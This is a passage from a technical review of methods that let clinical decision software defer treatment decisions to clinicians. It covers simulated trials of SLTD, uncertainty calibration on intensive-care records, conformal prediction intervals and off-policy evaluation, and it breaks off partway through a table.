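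This view conflicts with deferral even when the system selects the cases to defer perfectly. If it defers 20% of decisions to clinicians, nobody reasons about the other 80% in the way that Parsons and Rodman require. However, a patient gains little from having someone accountable for her treatment if the software's plan would have given her a better chance of living. Accountability may improve decisions, as they argue, because a clinician who is accountable for the result weighs the options differently. But that is a claim about how well clinicians decide, which can be tested against patient outcomes.

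Their point about patients' goals is harder to answer. One patient may prefer a slightly lower chance of survival to a treatment likely to leave her on dialysis. If the reward counts only survival, the software will assign high confidence to a plan she would refuse. Her preference does not widen any posterior, so none of the deferral rules would detect the conflict. The shortlist of treatments in *Set-Valued Policy Learning* partly solves this, because the clinician can weigh what the data leave out. It does not help when one treatment is clearly better for survival and the patient wants another.

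Keeping a clinician in charge doesn't settle who is accountable either. Habli and colleagues describe two traditional conditions for moral responsibility: control over a decision, and enough understanding of it and its likely consequences. A doctor who approves a recommendation from opaque software meets each condition only partly. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved fully meets both, and that developers and safety engineers should share accountability.

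The law is no clearer. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reported in August that the question of who would be liable for AI errors remained largely unaddressed. In October the AMA published its own view of how the parties should divide responsibility, as Muoio (2026) reported in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*

Deferral adds a case that neither condition fits well. In the 1,000-decision example, the detector misses 20 harmful plans. No clinician considered those decisions, and the people who set the threshold never saw the patients.

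## Experiments on simulated patients

A simulator can treat the same patient twice, once with the software's dose and once with the doctor's, which no hospital can do. Researchers who wrote the simulator's dynamics themselves also know which decisions the software should have handed over to the doctor. Joshi and colleagues tested SLTD entirely in simulation, using an invented problem with eight states, a simulator of type 1 diabetes, and two HIV case studies built from patient records.

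### The four tasks

In the eight-state task, a simulated patient starts in state 0 and moves towards state 7 over 15 steps. Each step earns 1 point, except in state 6, where it loses 5. There are two actions, and in states 2, 3 and 4 the target policy favours the one that makes state 6 more likely. From step 5 to step 12 the two actions swap effects, but the target policy also swaps its preference, so it still favours the riskier action. The risk of reaching state 6 also grows during those steps. States 2, 3 and 4 still earn 1 point per step, so the immediate reward does not reflect this risk.

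The diabetes task uses an open-source version of a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Each run follows an adolescent for 24 hours, with a choice every 15 minutes among 25 combinations of insulin and bolus doses. The state is one of 13 blood glucose ranges. During the day, the patient's glucose absorption and insulin response gradually change to those of a different patient. The target policy was learned from patients who don't change, so it fits less well as the day goes on. A second policy, learned from changing patients, stands in for the clinician but takes a random action some of the time.

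For the HIV case studies, Joshi and colleagues used data on 32,960 patients from EuResist, a database of responses to antiretroviral drugs. The records cover 14 years on average, in intervals of four to six months. The actions are the 25 most common drug combinations. In case I, the target policy is a first-line therapy, and deferring moves the patient to the second-line therapy that guidelines recommend when the virus becomes resistant. In case II, the target policy is a first-line therapy for one HIV subtype, but the patients carry different strains that evolve faster. Deferring gives them a therapy that clinical collaborators chose for those strains.

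Each entry below is the average total reward over 1,000 simulated courses, with the deferral rate in brackets. The scales differ between tasks, so entries are comparable only within a column.

| Who decides | Eight-state | Diabetes | HIV I | HIV II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target policy alone | −1.80 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Stand-in expert alone | 5.49 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| SLTD | 8.03 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |
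| SLTD, one sampled model | 8.01 (51%) | 36.7 (30%) | 9.3 (52%) | 6.5 (37%) |
| SLTD, stationary | 5.59 (100%) | 34.3 (100%) | 11.0 (63%) | 4.3 (32%) |
| SLTD, one-step | 5.58 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) | 4.6 (34%) |
| Madras and colleagues' method | 5.73 (100%) | 35.4 (33%) | 3.3 (40%) | 5.0 (36%) |
| Mozannar and Sontag's method | 6.37 (47%) | −15.2 (1%) | 3.8 (29%) | 4.7 (42%) |
| Permanent handover | 3.04 (51%) | 13.3 (0%) | not tested | not tested |

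SLTD has the highest value in every column. In the eight-state task, a perfect course would earn 15 points, and each step in state 6 earns 6 points fewer than a step elsewhere. The scores therefore correspond to about 2.8 steps in state 6 under the target policy, 1.6 under the expert and 1.2 under SLTD.

### How a mixture can beat the expert

SLTD scores higher than both the software and the expert, even though it only chooses between them. Suppose that half of all patients have a 90% chance of survival under the software and 80% under the expert, and that the other half have 60% and 70%. Either one alone would save 75% of patients, while sending each patient to the better of the two would save 80%.

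If the dynamics model is exactly right and deferral carries no penalty, SLTD's backward calculation guarantees a result at least as good as either policy. At the last step, it picks the policy with the higher value in each state. One step earlier, both choices lead into that improved last step, so picking the better one again cannot do worse than following the same policy throughout. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step. SLTD should therefore score above the expert when the records are good enough to learn accurate dynamics, as they evidently were in the eight-state and diabetes tasks.

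Part of the advantage in the diabetes task may come from how the researchers built the expert. The expert takes some actions at random, and the software can avoid these mistakes by keeping control where its own plan is sound. Real clinicians make mistakes too, but probably fewer that are unrelated to the patient's condition, and a model trained on their records may have more trouble identifying their mistakes.

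SLTD's lead over the expert in HIV I is also uncertain. The difference is 0.67 points, and the printed margins of error combine to 0.65. Those margins may be too narrow. In the eight-state task, the stationary and one-step versions deferred every decision to the expert, yet scored about 0.1 points more than the expert, a larger difference than the margins allow. SLTD's 2.5-point lead in the eight-state task is far too large for this to matter. In HIV I, the safer conclusion is that SLTD did about as well as the expert while leaving two-thirds of the decisions to the software.

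### Which parts of the method helped

The best evidence for early deferral comes from the eight-state task, where the right answer is known. With the deferral cost set to zero, SLTD tended to defer in states 2, 3 and 4, before the patient reached state 6. The one-step version and the permanent-handover method did not defer until state 6. In the HIV studies, SLTD was more likely to defer once treatment had failed to control the virus or resistance had appeared. Deferring at that point makes clinical sense, but the harm has already begun, so these results are weaker evidence that SLTD anticipates harm.

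Looking ahead made no measurable difference in the diabetes task, probably because insulin acts within hours. The one-step version, which compares only immediate rewards, scored 36.8 against SLTD's 36.9, with nearly the same deferral rate. In the eight-state task, the reward depends only on the current state, so every action has the same immediate reward. After tuning, the one-step version deferred everything. It did much worse than SLTD in both HIV studies, where a drug's effect on resistance can take years to appear.

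The stationary version fits one dynamics model to all time steps. In the eight-state task, each action is better for about half of the course, so pooling the steps hides most of the difference between the actions. This version also performed worse in the HIV simulation, where the virus evolves.

However, the dynamics in the eight-state task change about as sharply as possible. *Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021), the first version of the work, used a similar task in which outcomes became more random over time but the better action stayed the same. On that task, the stationary version did slightly better than SLTD, 5.94 against 5.85, because each of its estimates drew on more records. Fitting a separate model for each step is therefore worthwhile only if the illness really changes over time.

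The 2021 version also included a sepsis simulator with 720 states, which the later version dropped. Joshi and colleagues learned its dynamics from 200 simulated ten-step courses and made the target policy choose at random from the third step on. SLTD scored −0.34, and the target policy alone scored −0.83. The stationary version of SLTD scored −1.46, so deferring based on a badly specified model was worse than never deferring.

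The supervised methods, which treat each decision as a separate case, did worse than SLTD, though the comparison is not always fair. Mozannar and Sontag's method scored −15.2 in the diabetes task, far below the target policy, while deferring only 1% of decisions. It recommends its own treatments, so this score mostly reflects bad treatment rather than when it deferred. In the eight-state task, its score has a margin of error of ±2.2 points, wide enough to include SLTD's score.

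Joshi and colleagues adapted Madras and colleagues' method to use the same target policy as SLTD, which makes the adapted version the better comparison. It came within 1.5 points of SLTD in the diabetes task with fewer deferrals. In HIV I it deferred 40% of decisions to the expert but scored 3.3, lower than either the target policy or the expert alone, evidently because its deferrals were badly timed.

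The table lacks a baseline that defers at random, at the same rate as SLTD. The stand-in expert is much better than the target policy in every task, so even random deferral would probably raise the score. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the gain over the target policy comes from choosing when to defer.

### One sampled model or two hundred

SLTD's Bayesian part is its use of many dynamics models drawn from a posterior. To test it, Joshi and colleagues replaced the 200 sampled models with one. In the two tasks with known dynamics, the value changed only slightly, within the margins of error. In the diabetes task, the single model even led to fewer deferrals, 30% instead of 40%. In the HIV studies, however, the value fell sharply, from 14.8 to 9.3 and from 8.8 to 6.5.

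Joshi and colleagues conclude that model uncertainty was low in the first two tasks and substantial in the HIV task. In the example courses from the first two tasks, model uncertainty made up about 1% of the variance, which fits their conclusion. The share was about 9% in the 2021 sepsis simulator, which had many states and few records.

A 1% share of the variance corresponds to 10% of the standard deviation, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. In the diabetes example, the standard deviation from model uncertainty is 5.8 points, around a mean outcome of 73.7. The deferral rule compares averages, in which outcome randomness largely cancels out, so an error of 5.8 points in an average could change a decision. The error would matter less if it affected the software's value and the expert's equally. Whether it does is unclear from the reported figures, which give the uncertainty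 in one outcome, not in the gain from deferring.

The HIV result has two weaknesses as evidence for using many models. The first is that Joshi and colleagues scored every method in a *maximum-likelihood* model, the single model under which the records are most probable, because nobody knows the true dynamics of HIV in these patients. With plenty of data, a posterior centres close to that model. The 200 sampled models are then scattered around it, so decisions based on all of them will tend to score well in it, while a single draw may lie some distance away. The version with 200 models could therefore score better even if the fitted dynamics were wrong about real patients.

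Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that an error in the fitted dynamics would bias the comparison. Liu and colleagues warn more generally that a learned simulator can amplify bias when it is wrong. In the earlier example of a drug given mostly to severe cases, a simulator fitted to records without severity would estimate 72% survival with the software when the true figure is 60%. It would overestimate survival in the same way for any method tested in it.

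The other weakness is that one random draw is a poor substitute for a good single estimate. Suppose the posterior for the gain from deferring is a normal distribution with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 2, and deferral costs nothing. A system that used the mean would always defer. A system that drew one model at random would keep the decision 31% of the time, because the gain under that model would be negative. With 200 draws, about 69% would favour deferral, so a system with a threshold of 0.4 would almost always defer. In this example, the 200 models do no better than the mean, and the single draw does worse only because it adds noise.

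The experiment therefore shows that the sampled HIV models differ enough to change decisions. It doesn't show that representing this uncertainty beats using one well-fitted model, or that patients would benefit. A clearer test would use a simulator with known dynamics, gradually reduce the number of records, and compare the 200 models with their average. If the Bayesian part is useful, its advantage should grow as the number of records falls.

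### What the scores leave out

In all of these experiments, the expert is a policy set in advance rather than a clinician making treatment decisions. A program learned the policy in the diabetes task, and in the HIV studies it came from guidelines or from the researchers' clinical collaborators. "Deferring" in the HIV studies means switching between two drug strategies. Neither strategy can represent a doctor who takes over and notices, as a doctor might, that the patient has stopped taking the tablets.

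The values also include no penalty for deferring. A diabetes run has 96 decisions, so a 40% deferral rate means 38 handovers a day for one patient, or one about every 38 minutes, which no clinic could staff. Compared with the version that used a single model, SLTD made between nine and ten more handovers a day and gained 0.25 points, so the extra models are worth using only if the penalty for a handover is less than about 0.03 points. Joshi and colleagues plotted value against deferral rate for all the settings they tried and report that SLTD had the best trade-off, but the single-model version was close behind in the eight-state and diabetes tasks.

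The table shows each method at its best settings. Joshi and colleagues tried 66 combinations of 11 costs and 6 thresholds for SLTD, but only the 11 costs for Madras and colleagues' method. This search is harmless to patients in a simulator, but a hospital would have to choose settings from records, without seeing the true value of each, and would probably choose worse ones.

The experiments also made deferral easier than it would be in practice, because the deferral rule was trained on records of the same changing patients it was then tested on. They show that deferral can protect patients from a target policy that no longer fits them, but they do not test what happens when the deferral rule itself no longer fits, for example because the hospital has started admitting sicker patients since collecting the records.

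### Testing a policy outside the model that trained it

Researchers studying treatment policies without deferral have begun to test that kind of mismatch. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier learned policies for adaptive therapy in prostate cancer had been tested only on the models used to train them. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug abiraterone before it kills all the drug-sensitive cancer cells, because those cells compete with the resistant ones. In a small trial, doctors paused the drug when PSA, a blood marker, fell below half its starting value, and resumed it when PSA returned to the starting value.

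Xie and colleagues used a simulator fitted to the PSA records of 32 patients. The simulated cancer took an average of 50.4 months to progress under a learned policy, compared with 29.6 months under the trial's rule. When they added errors of up to about 20% to the simulated PSA readings, the learned policy lost a substantial part of its benefit, and the trial's rule became only slightly better than continuous treatment. Training the policy on inaccurate readings recovered nearly all of its lost benefit.

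They also trained a policy against an adversary that shifts the tumour's dynamics within set limits. It did almost as well as the original policy when the dynamics were as expected, and better when they were not. The policy never defers, and its test patients still follow the same basic equations as its training patients. But training under one set of dynamics and testing under others would work equally well for SLTD.

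*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on a different mismatch, between an individual patient and the average patient. The benchmark turns each patient's intensive-care record into a separate simulator. A neural network combines simplified equations of physiology with corrections learned from the record, and predicts the patient's state after any length of time. The sepsis version has 770 simulated patients, 70 of them held out for testing. The score is SOFA, a measure of organ failure in which lower is better. A separate safety measure is the share of time that blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, stays below 4 mmol/L.

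With fixed decision times, test patients had an average SOFA score of 7.3 after 96 hours under a single policy for all patients, 6.6 under policies for clusters of similar patients, and 5.6 under policies trained on each test patient's own simulator. The last figure is a best-case reference, since no hospital has a finished simulator of a newly arrived patient. Letting the policy choose when to intervene lowered the average SOFA score over the whole course, but for the cluster policies it also reduced the share of time with safe lactate from 91% to 88%. Reward can therefore improve while safety worsens, and a deferral rule based only on reward would not account for this.

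MedGym has no option to defer, but it would suit a test of deferral well. The single policy for all patients could serve as the target policy, and the simulators would show which patients it fails. The cluster policies did better for 71% of patients, so it evidently fails many of them. The main obstacle is that each simulated patient is one network fitted to one record. It includes random variation but no alternative models of the same patient, and what Wang and colleagues call the "true" response to a dose the patient never received is itself an extrapolation.

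### Using uncertainty to adjust the dose

Two further projects put model uncertainty into the choice of treatment. Li and Kolmanovsky (2025), in *Symptom-Driven Personalized Proton Pump Inhibitors Therapy*, studied drugs that suppress stomach acid. Too much acid causes reflux and too little causes digestive discomfort, and patients rate both from 1 to 10. A neural network with Monte Carlo dropout predicts the ratings, and each day a controller lowers the dose by 20%, keeps it or raises it by 20%. It penalises any plan for which

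$$\mu + \beta\sigma > \theta,$$

where μ is the predicted rating, σ the spread across dropout masks, θ the highest acceptable rating and β the degree of caution. With β = 1.28 and a limit of 4, for example, a predicted rating of 3.2 is acceptable if σ is 0.5, since the sum is 3.84. If σ is 1, the sum is 4.48 and the controller looks for another dose. A system with deferral could ask a doctor at that point. Li and Kolmanovsky allow a clinician to override the dose, but have no rule for when to call one.

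They trained the network on 100 virtual patients, adapted it to each of 20 new ones using 30 days of symptoms, and then ran the controller for 300 days. The controller kept symptoms within the limits at least 95% of the time and used over 65% less drug than a fixed twice-daily regimen. That regimen was set at the 95th percentile of estimated need, so any method that adapts the dose would probably have used much less drug. There was no comparison with a controller that ignores σ, so it is also unclear whether the uncertainty estimate contributed. The network predicts only an average rating, so σ leaves out the random variation in how patients report symptoms, and the formula's stated probability may not hold.

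The master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (Shiranthika, 2021) plans chemotherapy by combining MOPO's penalty for model uncertainty with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of treatments that the records don't support. The data came from 40 patients with advanced colon cancer, and the model recommends doses of up to six drugs. Its hand-made reward scale gives 120 points for a complete response, 30 for stable disease, −60 for progression and −200 for death, with smaller amounts for changes in tumour size, weight and side effects.

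In Shiranthika's example patient, the recommended doses earned more reward than the oncologist's, but the model estimated that reward itself, with no independent simulator to check it. Across seven test patients, the average difference between the recommended doses and those the patients had received fell from 190 to 87 mg as the number of training patients rose from 5 to 27. This shows that the model came closer to the oncologists' practice, but not whether it improved on it.

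The model always recommends a dose, even when it differs greatly from the oncologist's. For one patient it recommended 320 mg of irinotecan, 48% more than the 216 mg the oncologist had given, and the thesis calls the difference clinically acceptable. Irinotecan can cause severe diarrhoea and a dangerous fall in white blood cells, and the oncologist may have had a reason for the lower dose that is not in the records. The uncertainty penalty was applied only during training, so the finished system would not have prompted anyone to ask about the lower dose.

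## Tests of uncertainty estimates on real patient records

Deferral can protect patients only if the system is less certain about the predictions it gets wrong. Researchers can check this using hospital records. They keep some past patients' records out of training, have the model predict those patients' outcomes, and compare its predictions and uncertainty estimates with the recorded outcomes.

### How to check a stated uncertainty

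Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of death, about 30 of them should die. Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, measure departures from this with the *expected calibration error*. It sorts *N* predictions into bins and averages the gaps between prediction and outcome:

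$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert o_b-p_b\rvert$$

For mortality, *n_b* is the number of patients in bin *b*, *p_b* their average predicted risk and *o_b* the share who died. Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk for 800 patients, 7% of whom die, and a 40% risk for another 200, 35% of whom die. The error is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 percentage points. A low error doesn't make a model useful, though. If 13% of all patients die, a model that predicts a 13% risk for everyone is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

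For continuous outcomes such as blood pressure, the equivalent test is *interval coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside the predicted range. Suppose a model gives 95% intervals for the noon blood pressure of 200 patients, and 190 readings fall inside, so coverage is 95%. If 180 patients were stable and 20 were in shock, those 190 could be 178 stable patients and 12 in shock. Coverage would then be 99% for the stable patients but 60% for those in shock, so the intervals would be far too narrow for the patients who most need a correct warning. Interval width also matters, because an interval from 0 to 300 mmHg would cover every patient but be too wide to be useful.

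Another test more closely resembles deferral. Researchers discard the most uncertain tenth of the predictions, then the next tenth, and so on, measuring the error in the remaining predictions each time. If the error falls no faster than it would with random discarding, the uncertainty estimates don't help choose which decisions to defer.

Researchers can also leave a recognisable group, such as emergency admissions, out of the training data and check whether the model's uncertainty is higher for those patients. The usual score is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen patient from the left-out group has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen patient from the groups used in training. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

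Calibration on a yes-or-no outcome doesn't measure model uncertainty. In the earlier example, drug A had a 75% success rate estimated from ten patients. If 75% is right, the prediction is calibrated, however uncertain the system's estimate is. SLTD's rule depends on the spread of the sampled models around such averages, so a hospital could confirm that its patient model is well calibrated and still not know whether that spread is a sound basis for deferral.

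### Mortality predictions in intensive care

Four studies from 2019 and 2020 applied these tests to MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. All four used real outcomes, predicting whether patients would die in hospital, but none predicted the effect of a treatment.

In *Modeling the Uncertainty in Electronic Health Records*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2019) used 21,139 stays and estimated only the uncertainty that comes from noisy data. They split the test patients in half by uncertainty. In the more certain half, the AUC for mortality was 0.859, meaning that 86% of the time, a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. In the less certain half, the AUC was 0.792. When they deleted measurements at random, the uncertainty rose and the predictions got worse.

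Restoring the deleted measurements helped most for patients with above-median uncertainty and a mid-range predicted risk, although the gain in AUC was only about 0.5%. For those patients, a system might do better to request another blood test than to defer the decision.

In *Bayesian Modelling in Practice*, Ruhe, Cinà and colleagues (2019) measured a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty as the variance of predictions across networks drawn from the approximate posterior. The most uncertain 20% of patients accounted for about 20 times as much prediction loss as the most certain 20%. Part of the explanation is mathematical. If the sampled predictions for a patient have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their average must lie between 4% and 96%. This rules out the very largest losses when the networks disagree that much, but not when they agree on a wrong answer.

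The 20-fold difference in loss is weaker support for deferral than it looks. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. The expected loss is 0.10 for a patient whose risk of death is known to be 2%, and 0.67 for one whose risk is known to be 40%. Even a perfect model therefore has about seven times the expected loss on the second patient, and a doctor may be unable to predict that patient's outcome any better. To be useful for deferral, the uncertainty estimate needs to identify the worse predictions among patients with similar predicted risks.

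Ruhe and colleagues also trained the network on every patient in the database except its 7,821 newborns, then tested it on the newborns. They replaced features that would easily identify newborns, such as age and weight, with average values from the training data. The network's uncertainty was still about 230% higher for the newborns on average. When they instead left African American patients out of the training data, its uncertainty was 130% higher for those patients. They concluded that such a network can effectively identify patients unlike those it was trained on.

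### Equal scores, different patients

Dusenberry and colleagues trained 200 recurrent networks on MIMIC-III that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. The networks performed almost identically by the usual measures. Their AUC for predicting mortality averaged 0.862, with a standard deviation of 0.003, and their calibration error averaged 1.6 percentage points.

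For some patients, however, the highest and lowest predicted risks were as much as 57.5 percentage points apart. The range of 200 predictions exaggerates the typical disagreement. If the predictions followed a normal distribution, a range that wide would correspond to a standard deviation of about 10 points, which is still enough to change decisions. When Dusenberry and colleagues set each network's alarm threshold to catch 70% of deaths, the networks disagreed on whether to raise the alarm for some patients. Networks that did better for men tended to do worse for women, with a correlation of −0.44.

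This result applies to medDreamer and other patient models that rely on a single trained network. Any one of the 200 networks would have passed a population-level test, but its user could not know for which patients a network trained with another seed would have given a different output.

### Patients unlike those in the records

The encouraging result on newborns did not extend to most other groups. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) ran broader tests at Pacmed, the Amsterdam company behind the earlier study. They compared single networks, dropout, Bayesian networks and three kinds of ensemble on 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU, a database covering many US hospitals. Most models predicted mortality well, with AUCs of about 0.85.

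The first test corrupted the data by multiplying one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. In most models, uncertainty fell as the multiplier grew, when it should have risen, and using it to detect the corrupted data became much worse than guessing.

The shape of these models can explain the result. Suppose three networks have learned that the risk of death rises with blood lactate. At a lactate of 4 mmol/L, they estimate the risk at 27%, 35% and 45%. If someone types 40 instead, all three follow the same upward trend and estimate a risk above 99.99%. A classifier is most confident far from the boundary between predicting survival and predicting death, and this input is far from that boundary even though it is also far from anything in the training data. Adding more networks to an ensemble shifts the boundary slightly but does not remove the problem.

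The second test left groups defined by ethnicity, sex, diagnosis or type of admission out of the training data. Newborns were the only group that any method reliably identified as new. Emergency admissions are the most worrying case, because the models were barely better than guessing at identifying them as new and their mortality AUC for this group was only 0.71 to 0.74. A hospital that trained its models on other patients would get poor predictions for emergency admissions, without a warning.

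The third test trained the methods on one database and tested them on the other, in both directions. The two sets of records hardly overlapped when Ulmer and colleagues plotted them together, yet most methods failed to detect the change. A few did better when trained on MIMIC-III and tested on eICU, but not the other way round. Mortality predictions carried over well between the databases, so failing to detect the change would have done little harm here. For the same reason, a system that deferred on every patient from a new source would have withheld many sound predictions.

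Simple models that estimate how typical a patient's readings are, without considering the outcome, did best at detecting corrupted values and the change of database. They too struggled to detect most of the patient groups, probably because those patients' readings were mixed in with everyone else's. A hospital could run such a detector alongside its patient model to catch typing errors and changes of equipment, but could not rely on it to detect a new kind of patient.

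The two Pacmed studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Newborns differed from the training patients on a larger share of features than any other group, and both studies found that models could detect them. The studies disagree mainly about groups that differed less, for which they also used different measures. The earlier study compared average uncertainty, while the later one tested whether uncertainty separates individual patients.

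A group's average uncertainty can rise a lot even when uncertainty barely separates the group from other patients. Suppose 90% of an unfamiliar group are no more uncertain than anyone else, and the other 10% are 14 times as uncertain. The group's average is then 130% above the usual level, but the AUC for telling the group apart from other patients is only 0.55. A system that deferred on high uncertainty would catch the 10% and miss the rest. This may not be the whole explanation, because the type of Bayesian network used in the earlier study trained badly on the later study's 588 features and reached a mortality AUC of only 0.63.

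These failures concern classifiers, and a dynamics model may behave differently. A dynamics model that predicts lactate itself does not restrict its output to between 0 and 1, so its networks' predictions can differ more on unusual inputs. SLTD with discrete states has a different weakness. It must assign every patient to an existing state, so an unusual patient gets the same narrow posterior as the common patients in that state.

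### From one prediction to a course of treatment

A deferral system forecasts many steps ahead, which makes it harder for its intervals to cover a patient's whole course. If each of 20 readings has a 95% chance of falling inside its interval, and misses are independent, all 20 fall inside only 36% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require each interval to cover its reading 99.7% of the time. Misses in a real patient tend to cluster, so with 95% intervals the true figure for the whole course would be between 36% and 95%, and developers have to measure it.

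*Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation* compared its model's coverage with that of an earlier continuous-time model that used Monte Carlo dropout, for predictions one, two and three steps ahead. The new model updates the patient's hidden state continuously as measurements arrive, so it needs no fixed time windows. The network's weights follow a random path over time, and each path drawn from the approximate posterior is one possible patient model.

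The test patients were simulated, with tumours that grew or shrank under chemotherapy, radiotherapy or both. The Bayesian model's 95% to 99% intervals almost always contained at least the stated share of outcomes, and they were narrower than the dropout model's. The dropout model's intervals often contained less than the stated share, and the gap between the methods grew with longer forecasts. The comparison gives the Bayesian model an advantage, because the dropout model doesn't estimate the randomness in outcomes, which would widen its intervals.

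A fairer test used model uncertainty alone. As the researchers withheld the most uncertain cases, the Bayesian model's error in the estimated treatment effect fell steadily. The dropout model's error changed almost as if they were withholding cases at random, so a deferral rule based on that model would have been little better than chance at selecting patients.

Deng and colleagues found dropout more useful. They added it, along with ensembles, to g-computation, which simulates how patients would progress under a chosen strategy. This improved both the calibration of the predictions and the decisions based on them. They used two simulated datasets and one set of real sepsis records, but could check predictions for strategies a patient had not received only in the simulated data.

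Delphi-2M, a model that Fan and colleagues describe, makes much longer forecasts for real people. Its developers trained it on data from 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank study to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, and it can generate health histories up to 20 years long. They then validated it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing any of its parameters. This is a demanding test of whether disease forecasts carry over to another country, but it doesn't test predictions of how people would respond to a change of treatment.

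### Conformal intervals when practice changes

Conformal prediction doesn't require the model's own uncertainty estimates to be accurate, because it relies on the model's errors on held-out patients. For a 95% interval, the developer measures how far each held-out outcome fell outside or inside the model's range, then adjusts every range by the 95th percentile of those distances.

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) adapts the method to patients tested at irregular times. It uses facts known at the first visit, such as sex and the first reading, to predict a band for later readings with a coverage guarantee. These inputs don't include later treatment, so the band describes patients under whatever care they received.

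*Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects in a Multiple Decision Point Framework* deals with treatment and with change over time. It gives each held-out case *k* a weight *w_k*, and for a target of 1 − α its basic guarantee becomes

$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\sum_k w_k\,d_k,$$

where *d_k* measures how much the distribution of errors would change if case *k* swapped places with the new patient. If half of the weight falls on old cases with a *d_k* of 0.2 and the rest on interchangeable ones, a 95% guarantee drops to 85%. Giving recent cases more weight reduces the loss when practice has changed.

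Bose and Dempsey simulated a treatment that turned from helpful to harmful at step 500 of 520. When all held-out cases had equal weight, the intervals' coverage fell below its target after the change, because more than 95% of those cases came from before it. When the weights shrank by a factor of 0.7 with each step back in time, the intervals widened and kept their coverage. In a second simulation, the change came after training ended. Coverage dropped under both schemes but recovered faster under the one that favoured recent cases. A hospital's intervals can therefore be wrong after a new drug or protocol arrives, until enough outcomes under the new practice come in.

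Bose and Dempsey also applied the method to 1,563 medical interns whose phones sent them a randomly chosen type of health notification, or none, each week for six months. Nobody can observe an intern's mood in the same week both with and without a notification, so they checked coverage on a surrogate for the effect. One version of the surrogate takes the model's predicted effect and adjusts it by the error in the intern's predicted outcome, scaled up if the intern's assignment was unlikely. This surrogate is correct on average over many interns but can be far off for a single intern. For example, if the model predicts a mood of 7 with or without a notification, and an intern who had a one-in-four chance of receiving none receives none and reports 6, the surrogate effect of notifications is +4.

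Coverage of the surrogates was between 94% and 96%. In simulations, where the true effects were known, the intervals covered them more often than they covered the surrogates, so the method seems cautious. But the 95% intervals for the effect on mood were between 5.6 and 5.9 points wide on a scale from 1 to 10. Intervals that wide would seldom show whether a notification helps or harms. A system that deferred whenever the interval included zero would defer on nearly everyone, even though its coverage was close to the intended 95%.

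### Outcomes of treatments not given

The interns' treatment probabilities were known because a computer had assigned the notifications at random. In hospital records, hidden confounding can let a model pass every test on recorded outcomes and still be wrong about the effect of treatment. In the earlier example of a drug that doctors gave mostly to severe cases, the model that made the drug look harmful would be perfectly calibrated on recorded outcomes.

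Even without hidden confounding, the records can test a forecast only for patients whose care matched the plan. The review *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* describes a sepsis treatment plan that researchers derived from data on 3,855 patients, but the effective number whose care followed the plan was only a few dozen. The number of matching patients falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. If doctors agree with the software on 70% of decisions, and each agreement is independent of the others, only 26 of 3,855 patients would match a plan through 14 steps. More records help only if some of the added patients received the treatments in question.

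With 26 patients, 95% intervals should miss one or two outcomes. Intervals that really cover only 85% of outcomes would miss about four on average, but they would have a 23% chance of missing two or fewer and appearing sound.

Developers can at least report coverage separately for common and rare treatments, since a single overall figure would hide any difference between them. For treatments too rare to check, they could have the system defer regardless of its stated uncertainty, as Gutman and colleagues' rule for heart failure already does through its propensity limits.

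## Estimating from hospital records whether a policy with deferral helps patients

*Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate the value of one policy from records produced under another. Researchers can use it to study whether more patients would live if the software chose some of their treatments, which even a well-calibrated forecast doesn't establish. They can reweight the patients whose care happened to match the policy, predict outcomes with a fitted model, or combine the two methods.

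### Weighting the stays that match

*Importance weighting* gives each hospital stay a weight that compares the probability of its treatments under the tested policy π with their probability under the clinician policy:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{clin}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The estimated value is the average of the outcomes, each multiplied by its weight. If the policy always gives the same dose in the same state, a stay gets a weight of zero if the clinicians depart from that dose even once. A step where they had a 50% chance of choosing the recommended dose and did choose it doubles the weight, because the stay also represents a similar patient who received something else.

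Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that estimating a policy's value from stays that match its recommendations works badly for sepsis. The only outcome is survival at the end, so a stay is useful only if all of its treatments match. Suppose clinicians choose the recommended dose half the time, independently at each step. A 15-step plan would then match one stay in 32,768. A database of 36,872 stays would contain about one match, and the estimate would depend on whether that patient lived.

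Deferral makes matches much more common. At a deferred step, the tested policy and the clinician policy are the same, so the ratio is 1. If the system defers at 10 of the 15 steps, only five treatments have to match, and about 1,150 stays qualify. The margins of error below are for 95% confidence and a true survival rate of 80%.

| Steps deferred, out of 15 | Matching stays | Margin of error in survival |
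|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no usable estimate |
| 5 | 36 | ±13 points |
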